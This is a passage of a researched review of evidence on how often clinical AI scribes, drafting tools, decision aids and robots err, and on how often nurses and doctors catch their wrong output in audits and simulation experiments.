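Fox and colleagues tested three commercial scribes on 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations in June and August 2026. No real patients took part. An AI model compared the notes with the transcripts and proposed thousands of possible errors, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to review. Two AI reviewers from different developers tried to refute each of these, and 618 remained. A physician upheld 20 of 21 sampled from the 618, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample.

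Taylor's audit used real visits but no recordings. Physicians in a 31-member pilot at the University of California, Davis, rated some of their own drafts in summer 2024, usually on the day of the visit. Two other audits counted smaller units. Asgari and colleagues (2025), whose work Fox and colleagues describe as vendor-affiliated, had 50 doctors annotate individual sentences. Menz and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, tested a scribe that also had video of simulated medication histories.

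| Audit | Material | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes from three scribes | At least one confirmed error in 31.3% of notes. Of all confirmed errors, 33.5% were wrong details, 29.3% additions, 23.1% omissions and 7.4% irrelevant or misplaced text |
| Taylor | 356 drafts from real visits | Omissions in 18% of drafts, invented content in 11.5%, real information wrongly included or attributed in 9.3% |
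| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 note sentences | Invented content in 1.47% of note sentences; omission of 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Menz and colleagues | 2,160 items in medication histories | 46 items wrong (2%), of which 36 were incorrect and 10 missing |

These rates differ less than they seem to, because the audits count different things. If 1.47% of sentences contain invented content and these errors occur independently, a 30-sentence note has about a 36% chance of containing at least one such sentence.

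The reviewer's strictness matters even more. Fox and colleagues had one of the AI reviewers reassess the possible errors in 115 of their notes. They had first told it to reject any it could, but now told it to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Strictness also helps explain why omissions make up only 23.1% of the errors they found, compared with 54–86% in earlier audits. Their reviewers confirmed 24.6% of suspected inventions but only 6.1% of suspected omissions, because whether a missing fact belonged in the note is a matter of judgement. The share of notes with an omission was similar in the Fox audit (15.4%) and Taylor's (18%).

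The share of clinically important errors is just as hard to estimate. Fox and colleagues graded 476 of 617 errors as critical, meaning they could plausibly change treatment or affect safety, but the review had already removed most minor errors. In Taylor's audit, 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%) had an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. That is probably an underestimate, because physicians could only rate the errors they noticed.

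Studies comparing AI scribes with people disagree on which write better notes, so the errors described above don't show that scribes are worse. *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* compared unreviewed AI notes with handwritten ones from 49 encounters at a South African hospital, and the handwritten notes had at least five times the rate of clinically significant errors. But in a Veterans Health Administration study announced by UW Medicine (2026), which gave recordings of five standardised visits to 11 scribes and 18 clinicians, the human notes were better. Much of the difference may be because those clinicians worked from recordings, while the South African notes came from ordinary hospital work.

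Errors are more likely for some patients than others. According to *Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test*, one scribe was much less accurate for patients with a phonological impairment, which affects the pattern of speech sounds. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested two scribes on simulated visits that contained 20 interpreting mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other 12. Ten of the 20 were mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, and the scribes carried over eight and ten of these. A clinician who doesn't speak the patient's language is unlikely to notice such mistakes.

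### Errors left in the signed note

None of these audits counted the errors left after a clinician reviewed and signed the note. Fox and colleagues examined only what the products generated, and Taylor's ratings also concern drafts. The clinician's signature is hospitals' main safeguard, but nobody has measured how well it works for current scribes.

Experience with older dictation software is a poor guide to AI scribes, because the older software's errors were often easier to see. They were mostly transcription mistakes that garbled the sentence. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* found reported word error rates from 7.4% in general dictation to 97–98% in nursing documentation. AI scribes now turn the transcript into fluent prose, and *For the record* (2026), a review of voice technology, warns that these notes can still contain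 omissions and inventions serious enough to alter a patient's treatment.

The evidence on nurses is even more limited. These audits mostly sampled doctors' consultations, and none examined notes that ward nurses had drafted with an AI scribe.

### What staff do with drafted messages

Message-drafting tools let researchers compare the draft with the reply, because the records system keeps both. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to follow 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined the instructions to the model. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, and support staff preferred more empathetic ones. The tool drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered,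 so much of its output was unnecessary.

Figures were similar at other hospitals. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that staff in live pilots typically used between 12% and 20% of drafts, although one pilot reached 35.8% after adding nurses. In that pilot, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

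A low rate of use doesn't show that staff found the unused drafts wrong. A nurse may ignore a draft because a phone call is quicker, the message needs no answer, or the draft is too long. The New York log can't be used to tell these cases from those in which a nurse rejected a dangerous suggestion.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a study in which researchers analysed 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, and compared AI drafts with what clinicians would write. The drafts were often too long, contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, and failed to ask follow-up questions. One draft told a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea that her acid reflux drug might require a change of diet. Even if everything in it was true, the draft was unsafe because it did not ask whether she could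 be pregnant, as the physician did.

The comparison measures how far a draft departs from a clinician's reply, not how often the draft is wrong. Two good doctors would also reply differently, and adapting the model to each physician's writing style cut the editing needed by 26%. The researchers have not yet measured how long the editing takes. Tim Burdick, a physician on the team, says short drafts save about a quarter of the time, but a draft that needs 75% of its text changed may take longer than writing from scratch.

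### Whether editing shows that staff found the error

Hospitals can easily get editing figures, but these may not be a good measure of vigilance. In Taylor's pilot, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and made no changes to 14.9% of the 960 notes that had editing data. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

It is unclear whether physicians reviewed the notes they left unedited. They had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so every unedited note could have been correct and carefully read, but these notes could equally have gone unread. Nor does an edit necessarily mean that a physician found an error. If both samples represent the pilot as a whole, physicians edited about 85% of drafts and found a problem in only 32%, so they edited at least half of all drafts without having found an error.

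*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 edited notes and coded 713 edits. Forty percent concerned tests, procedures or orders, 27.3% concerned medication, and only 7.2% concerned language and style. Most edits therefore changed clinical content, which includes adding details that nobody had said aloud. The study had no recordings and checked neither version for correctness, so it can't show how many edits fixed errors or whether any introduced them.

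In the interviews by Guo and colleagues, 17 of the 30 clinicians said they edited to protect the record's accuracy. Twenty-five cited billing, legal or evidence requirements, and 26 wanted a more professional or concise note. A doctor who changes "due to diabetes" to "likely due to diabetes" may be correcting the model's overstatement or guarding against a lawsuit, and the edit looks the same either way. An edit in one paragraph also doesn't show that the doctor noticed a wrong dose in the next.

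Even when an edit corrects an error, it usually works like a workaround, because the clinician repairs one note and nobody responsible for the scribe learns that it failed. The physicians in Taylor's study could report errors through a survey that took a median of 38 seconds per note, but most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested, despite repeated reminders.

Editing figures, like counts of how often alerts fire, are more useful for spotting change. If many clinicians suddenly start rewriting medication lists after a software update, someone should investigate. A slow fall in editing is harder to interpret, because the drafts may be improving or clinicians may be paying less attention. To tell which, a hospital would have to compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings, or plant known errors in drafts and count how many of them clinicians correct.

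## Simulation experiments: whether clinicians catch wrong AI output

To measure how often staff catch a wrong score or draft, researchers deliberately include errors in the AI output they show clinicians. The cases are historical or invented, and the researchers know which outputs are wrong and record what the clinicians decide. The errors can be dangerous ones because no real patient's care depends on the decisions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that incorrect advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine out of ten studies. The size of the effect varies widely between experiments, and its cause is less clear.

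### Nursing students with a misleading risk score

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, and describe the experiment in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases, as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. The screen always showed the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared four conditions:

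- no AI help
- a prediction, shown as the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention
- annotations that marked the data most relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others. Participants did 53–67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96–120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

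These percentages express the change in participants' concern as a share of the gap between their average ratings of emergency and non-emergency patients without AI, so they are not error rates. For example, if unaided participants rate emergency patients 7 on average and the others 4, the gap is three points. If a falsely low prediction lowers their rating of an emergency patient from 7 to 4, their judgement is 100% worse, because the drop equals the gap. At 120% worse, the rating falls to 3.4, so the emergency patient causes less concern than a stable one normally would. The published figures describe the best and worst predictions in the experiment, and a typical prediction would have moved the ratings less.

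The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that participants found easy on their own. Participants who saw a misleading prediction for these cases consistently misjudged them, even though a hospital might expect staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes there.

Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo said that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". This is probably because readers still have to work out what an annotated sign such as a slowly rising heart rate means, while the bar shows a conclusion. Annotations without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect, improving judgement in some cases and harming it in others.

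### Errors planted in drafted replies

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors correct errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each received 18 patient messages with drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four of the drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days, to a stomach bug.

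On average, the 20 physicians missed two thirds of the four erroneous drafts, and only one corrected them all. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians. Only five caught the ketoacidosis, where the draft contained nothing odd in itself and the clues were in the patient's message.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and still left the error in, which editing figures from real use can't reveal.

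After the task, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use. A hospital that judged this tool by a satisfaction survey would have concluded that it was working well.

All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so it is unclear how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised trial, compared physicians' diagnoses with and without visible AI suggestions. The AI tool suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but physicians could see them in only half of the trial. When the AI was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where they could see its suggestions and in 19 of 47 (40%) where they could not, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors and AI tend to make mistakes on the same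 cases, so some of the errors that look like automation bias would have happened anyway.

### Trials with practising nurses and doctors

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on working nurses. The researchers recruited 59 registered nurses and nine physicians through an online survey panel and randomly assigned each to one of two series of 21 short written cases. In each series, ten of the AI's recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was correct. They gained ten points for each good decision and lost ten for each bad one.

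Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. They rated their trust in the wrong ones about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, so on average they sensed a difference in quality but often didn't act on it. The trial has clear weaknesses. Nobody checked the participants' credentials, and most nurses don't choose diagnoses for primary care patients in their work. The wrong recommendations were also tied to particular cases, which may have been harder than the others.

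In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), 223 nurses and physicians judged from photographs whether the skin around a wound was macerated, meaning softened by moisture. They worked first alone and then with AI recommendations, some of them wrong. The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high with a correct recommendation as with a wrong one. For example, if clinicians were right 50% of the time with wrong advice (odds of 1 to 1), they would be right 91% of the time with correct advice (odds of 10 to 1). Overall, adding the AI had no clear effect on accuracy, because the gains from correct advice and the losses from wrong advice roughly cancelled out.

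Participants in such trials often don't know that the tool can be wrong. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking describes a similar wound experiment in which half of the recommendations were incorrect. The researchers told participants to expect recommendations but not that some would be incorrect. A warning might have made people more careful.

However, AI training does not fully protect clinicians from wrong output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, each physician worked through six invented cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, and about 70% did so. The group that received suggestions with serious errors inserted had significantly lower diagnostic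 scores than the group that received error-free suggestions.

Doctors did much better in a simulated intensive care ward. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested 38 intensive-care doctors in a room with a mannequin they could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctors then saw an AI recommendation, which was unsafe for two of the patients. They could revise their doses, and said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation.

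In an experiment by Festor and colleagues, doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and stopped or sought a second opinion on 92%. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. The errors were unusually easy to catch because the unsafe doses were extreme and the final question prompted doctors to consider danger. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of doses may have inflated the stopping rate.

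### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

The evidence that explanations help users spot bad AI reasoning is poor, although developers often add them for that purpose. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations, which made their diagnoses less accurate, and that adding visual explanations did not remove the harm.

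Written explanations can be more persuasive than an answer alone, at least for people without medical training. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from images. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if they also saw a written explanation. Physicians resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. Seeing explanations did not make them significantly more accurate than seeing only the AI's answer, but it made their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. This could help on a ward if doctors who feel unsure call a colleague.

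Citations can have a similar effect to explanations. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians with a language model that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians answered each question alone, then read the model's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

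In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. When physicians thought that none of the sources supported the model's answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When they thought at least one source supported it, they kept their own in only eight of 23. Support from sources was still a useful guide overall, because the model was right about 93% of the time when most raters found support in its sources and 66% of the time when they did not. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may also have been the harder ones.

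An explanation can help clinicians catch unsafe AI advice only if they look at it. Festor and colleagues tracked where 19 of the doctors in their study looked. These doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they paid no more attention to the explanation.

### Students, experienced nurses and specialists

The Ohio State results may not apply to experienced nurses, because most participants were nursing students. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to estimate reliably how qualified staff behave. Evidence from other professions suggests that experienced staff would do better, but that wrong advice would still do some harm.

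*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
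|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists with different levels of experience performed almost equally when the AI's suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested only correct suggestions would have missed the benefit of experience. Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

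In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, wrong AI feedback also lowered accuracy more among students (9.6 percentage points) than across all participants (4.8 points). In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, which tested 20 radiology residents on written breast-imaging cases, the odds of automation bias were about 90% lower in the more advanced group. With so few residents, the true difference could be much smaller.

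Skill at the particular task may matter more than years of service. In the wound study by Kücking and colleagues, clinicians who had done well without AI had 2.4 times the odds of a correct decision, compared with 1.9 times for those with longer work experience. Correct advice had a much larger effect, at tenfold. An earlier wound experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, found that certified wound-care training reduced agreement with wrong recommendations.

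Specialists working in their own field can be hard to mislead. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes an online experiment in which dermatologists classified skin lesions with correct and incorrect AI advice. According to a summary by Choudhury and colleagues, the 223 participants relied more on correct than on incorrect advice, and more on themselves than on the AI. A nurse who has dressed wounds for 20 years may be just as hard to mislead about a wound, but easier to mislead about an unfamiliar blood result.

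There are few data on experienced nurses. In the trial by Choudhury and colleagues, 56% of participants had more than ten years' experience, and their trust fell more sharply than other participants' did when a recommendation was wrong. However, the analysis was exploratory and measured trust rather than acceptance. In *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, Tajima (2026) tried to calculate how accurate a tool must be for nurses to use it safely, but had to use data from lay people who used AI to predict the outcomes of speed dates.

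### Why clinicians miss wrong output

Clinicians may miss wrong AI output because they make less effort when a machine has already given an answer. They may also anchor on the output, staying close to the first figure they see, or lack independent evidence to check it against. If effort is the problem, more time might help, whereas anchoring might be easier to prevent by hiding the AI's answer until staff have recorded their own.

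Clinicians may miss wrong AI output because they put in less effort. Morey and colleagues reject this explanation because their later analyses suggested that participants could not reliably recognise when predictions were right or wrong. But someone who had only glanced at the patient's data would not recognise this either. The trial by Choudhury and colleagues provides better evidence against the explanation. Participants with 45 seconds per case accepted 50.5% of wrong recommendations, and those with no time limit accepted 49.5%, though the comparison is rough because the two groups saw different cases. In the study by Biro and colleagues, low effort could explain why some doctors sent faulty drafts unedited, but it is a weaker explanation for those who edited a draft and left the error in.

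Doctors can also look in the wrong place. In the simulated intensive care ward, they looked longer at the AI screen when the AI's advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at the chart, monitor or mannequin to find out why.

The dominance of the red bar in the Ohio State experiment is consistent with anchoring, but the effect doesn't require a number, because annotations alone also swayed participants. The AI's answer can also sway clinicians who have already reached their own. The physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues had committed to an answer before seeing the model's, and still abandoned a correct one in 17 of the 48 decisions where the model was wrong. Festor's doctors also chose their own doses first, and changed them in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's. Asking staff to record a judgement before they see the AI's may help, but it would not prevent every error. *AI Consilium*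 cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis both as a first opinion and as a second one. The trial result concerns overall performance, so it doesn't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

Clinicians can miss wrong AI output even when they have independent evidence to check it against, so a lack of evidence does not fully explain their errors. The Ohio State participants could see the vital signs and laboratory results, and the doctors who missed the ketoacidosis had the parent's or patient's message in front of them. Whether staff catch an error may depend on how easily they can use the evidence to test the output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. The main experiments with doctors and nurses broadly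 fit that pattern.

| Experiment | What participants could check against | Wrong output that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | The patient's message | 67% of faulty drafts, on average |
| *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* | A simulated consultation | Doctors gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 57% of cases (40% when it was hidden) |
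| Choudhury and colleagues | A short written case | 50% of wrong recommendations |
| Chanda and colleagues | Their own earlier answer and the cited sources | 35% of correct answers abandoned after wrong advice |
| Festor and colleagues | Their own earlier dose, a chart, a monitor and a mannequin | 17% of unsafe recommendations not stopped |

The experiments also differ in the participants' expertise, the severity of the errors and how the researchers counted a miss, so the table can't isolate the effect of evidence. The strongest support comes from a comparison within one experiment, by Chanda and colleagues, where physicians' resistance to wrong answers fell from 92% to 35% when a source seemed to back those answers. But the AI tool had chosen the sources, so a clinician who checked its answers against them was not making an independent check.

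### Rare errors and real patients

Errors are more frequent in these experiments than in most tools in use. Four of Biro's 18 drafts (22%), half the recommendations in the earlier wound experiment and 11 of 21 in the trial by Choudhury and colleagues were wrong. Physicians in Taylor's audit of an AI scribe found potentially serious errors in only 5.3% of drafts. People may behave differently when they see an error once a week rather than every few minutes.

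Clinicians on real wards would probably not do better, though. Biro and colleagues argue that people become less watchful as a tool becomes more reliable, so their participants may have missed errors because most drafts were fine. If so, staff would miss an even larger share of errors when errors are rarer. Tajima cites an experiment that supports this, in which lay people agreed with a model about 75% of the time when told that it was 60% accurate, and about 82% of the time when told that it was 95% accurate. The nurses tested by Choudhury and colleagues saw frequent errors and learned after every case whether the AI had been right, but they still accepted half of its wrong recommendations.

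A higher miss rate doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because errors may be rarer. At the error rate in Biro's experiment, 1,000 drafts would contain about 222 errors, and doctors who missed two thirds of them would send 148. At the rate in Taylor's audit, the same number of drafts would contain 53 serious errors, and doctors would send 42 even if they became so inattentive that they missed 80%. The experiments are therefore better evidence that human review is a weak safeguard than of how many patients wrong output harms. In real use, staff also don't have to start from a draft, and those in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* used only about a fifth of the drafts they received.

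The other difference is that a written case has no patient to examine. A nurse on a ward can see that someone is sweating, take their pulse again or ask how they feel. Festor's results give this objection some weight, since doctors who could examine a mannequin stopped most of the unsafe advice. But they had assessed the mannequin beforehand and did not re-examine it after seeing unsafe advice, and they seem to have caught the errors by comparing the AI's dose with their own.

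In practice, clinicians also use some AI tools without the patient present. A doctor answering a portal message has only the patient's words and the record, and a nurse watching a bank of remote monitors sees roughly what the Ohio State participants saw. The written experiments are a fair test of that work, but a poorer guide to how a nurse who already knows the patient would respond to a surprising score at the bedside.

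Real wards also have distractions that no simulation has fully reproduced. The doctors in Festor's study had no time pressure and saw one patient at a time, though the researcher playing the nurse tried three times to change each doctor's decision on one unsafe recommendation. Only two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and let unsafe advice through. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors. Counting those requests, juniors stopped or escalated 94% of the unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%, a difference that could be due to chance. Juniors would lose the protection of a second opinion on a night shift with no senior doctor free to give one.

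## Experiments with robots that fail in front of people

A robot that stops in a corridor or asks the same question five times is easier to notice than a wrong risk score. Researchers who study such robots therefore look mostly at whether people try again, follow the robot anyway or do the job themselves after a failure. Their participants are usually students or online volunteers, but a few experiments tested health-care staff.

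### Care workers and a robot that could not understand them

In *When Robots Fail*, the 2022 Berlin study, 30 care workers met a talking robot in a virtual-reality care-home kitchen. They had an average of 17 years' work experience, and only two had ever dealt with a robot.

In the first task, the robot described mistakes it had made with a patient's request, such as failing to find the patient's room again. Each participant heard both a human-like excuse (the robot was new and had trouble remembering routes) and a technical one (its map was not fully calibrated). The type of excuse did not significantly affect how reliable participants thought the robot was, how readily they forgave it or whether they wanted to use it. Women liked the robot more after the human-like excuse and men after the technical one, but the sample included only nine men.

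In the second task, participants asked the robot for the time. An experimenter played recordings in which the robot always said it had not understood and asked them to try again. Nineteen participants gave up on their own after an average of seven repetitions, typically by asking how long they should go on. The other 11 were still repeating the question when the experimenter stopped them at 15. The study's tolerance threshold of about seven failed requests excludes those 11. Counting them as 15 each raises the average to about ten.

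The robot gave some participants the same reply every time and asked others, in varied ways, to speak louder, slow down or rephrase. Both groups kept trying for the same length of time. About half of the participants held both themselves and the robot responsible, although nothing they said could have worked. Care workers who blame the way they spoke have less reason to report the robot.

The researchers expected tolerance to be lower in real care homes, where staff are short of time and have other demands on them. They considered even seven repetitions unworkable in daily nursing. Some participants may also have persisted because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. But nobody in the study needed the robot's answer, and a care worker halfway through moving a patient might try harder to get one.

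Newer robots may make fewer verbal errors. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot* found far fewer in a geriatric hospital unit after the robot was upgraded with a large language model, although the patients and their questions were different before and after the upgrade.

### Good and bad advice on a simulated labour ward

*Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* (Gombolay, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether staff rely more on advice from a robot than on the same kind of advice from a computer. Twenty-four nurses and doctors acted as a resource nurse, who assigns nurses and rooms to patients on a labour ward. Each completed four ten-minute simulation rounds. In two rounds, a small humanoid robot called Nao gave spoken advice with gestures, and in the other two, a computer gave the advice in a similar synthetic voice. The advice also appeared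 as text, and participants clicked to accept or reject it.

The good advice came from a program that had learned from the decisions of seven resource nurses. To produce bad advice, the researchers had the program recommend the options it ranked lowest, such as putting a new patient in an occupied room. Some participants received bad advice for two rounds and then good advice for two, while others received good advice first. Nobody told them which kind they were getting.

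| Adviser | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 188 of 208 (90%) | 26 of 204 (13%) |
| Computer | 176 of 203 (87%) | 21 of 214 (10%) |

Neither difference between the robot and the computer was statistically significant, so the robot's body did not clearly change how much staff relied on the advice. Average trust was about 4.2 out of 7 for both. Trust depended much more on the quality of the advice, averaging 5.2 for good advice and 3.2 for bad. Participants found the robot more sociable and likeable than the computer.

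Gombolay and colleagues argue that the robot's body helped when the quality of advice changed. In the round after a switch from good to bad advice, participants accepted 9 of the computer's 51 bad suggestions (18%). Participants who had received bad advice from the start accepted 4 of 60 (7%) in their second round. The difference was smaller for the robot. However, these counts are small, and the difference for the computer is significant only on a one-sided test, so the robot's advantage may not be real. Aldebaran, the robot's manufacturer, helped fund the study.

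These staff rejected bad advice much more often than the nurses tested by Choudhury and colleagues, who accepted half of the wrong recommendations. Some of the labour-ward advice was impossible to carry out, and the bad suggestions were grouped together, so one absurd suggestion could put a participant on guard for the rest of the round. Staff would not get this warning from a tool that is nearly always right.

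The team also tried the robot on a real labour ward for three hours. Three of the ten spoken questions failed because of background noise.

### Following a robot that has already failed

Two older experiments with the general public are the classic evidence that people will follow a robot they have seen malfunction. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), participants interacted with a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or erratically and then made unusual requests. The faults lowered trust but hardly affected whether participants complied. Compliance depended more on the request itself, including whether its effects could be undone.

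In the other experiment, Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a mock fire. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes how a robot led 42 volunteers, mostly students, to a meeting room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down. Smoke then filled the hallway, and the robot pointed to a back exit instead of the marked door they had entered through. All of them followed its directions, including those who had seen it fail earlier. They questioned it only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

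The researchers suspected that time pressure had led people to treat the robot as an authority figure. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The back exit was also a fairly reasonable suggestion, since there was smoke in the hallway.

Later evacuation research had similar results. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of a simulated crowd if the robot explained itself. In a talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Alan Wagner (2024) still concluded that people tend to overtrust robots. But Wagner worked on both the original fire study and the 2020 experiment, so these are not independent replications.

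Evidence from other groups is more mixed. *Politeness cannot make up for robots’ errors* (Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which errors lowered trust, and one in which people liked a faulty robot more than a perfect one when its errors were unrelated to the task. *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people talked with a humanoid robot. Its errors made them more suspicious, especially when it was expressive. According to IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, the expressive robot's errors also reduced its influence on their decisions, whereas Salem's participants trusted the faulty robot less but still complied. Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* notes that the 50 participants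 were young men and that the robot made only conversational errors.

The fire study is probably a poor guide to how a nurse would respond to a faulty delivery robot. The volunteers had to leave an unfamiliar building quickly, while a nurse knows the ward and can usually carry the medicine by hand.

### What these experiments measure

Salem's results show that trust ratings, compliance and repeated attempts don't measure the same thing. Ratings can also change in unexpected ways, as in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, where they fell after a block of trials without errors and rose after people had seen the robot fail. Compliance shows what people do, but a participant may obey a robot to please the experimenter. Participants in the Berlin study may have repeated their attempts for the same reason.

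Few experiments measure whether participants tell anyone about the fault, and some designs leave them little chance to do so. In Robinette's study, an experimenter announced the breakdown. In a 2026 study with hospital staff, participants could ask about a fault but got no useful answer. Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026), in *RFM-HRI*, tested 41 people, including 12 nurses and resident doctors, with a robotic crash cart, a trolley of emergency drugs and equipment. The cart used speech and lights to direct them to the right drawer. A researcher secretly controlled it and made it fail in four ways:

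- it said "Open the drawer" without saying which one
- it paused for three seconds before answering
- it indicated the wrong drawer
- it said that it had not understood

The most common reactions to these failures were confusion (31% of failed trials) and annoyance (26%). As failures accumulated, confusion became less common and frustration became more common. If a participant asked whether the cart was malfunctioning, the facilitator gave a scripted, neutral reply. This kept the experiment consistent, but a nurse who asked about the fault, as a hospital would want, learned nothing about it from the reply.

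Researchers may also exclude participants who miss a failure, though these people matter most for understanding silent failures. *Designing with Fallibility* (Muravyov and Cila, 2026), a critique of robot-failure research, cites a study that dropped four participants because the researchers could not be sure they had noticed the failure. That made sense for a study of reactions to failure, but a hospital would want to know whether those four missed it, and why. Muravyov and Cila also object that experiments usually test one person alone, while in care homes staff often have to reset the robot and calm the resident it has upset.

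Reporting would not be hard to measure. A researcher could leave a help-desk number beside the robot and count the calls.

### Whether apologies and friendliness help

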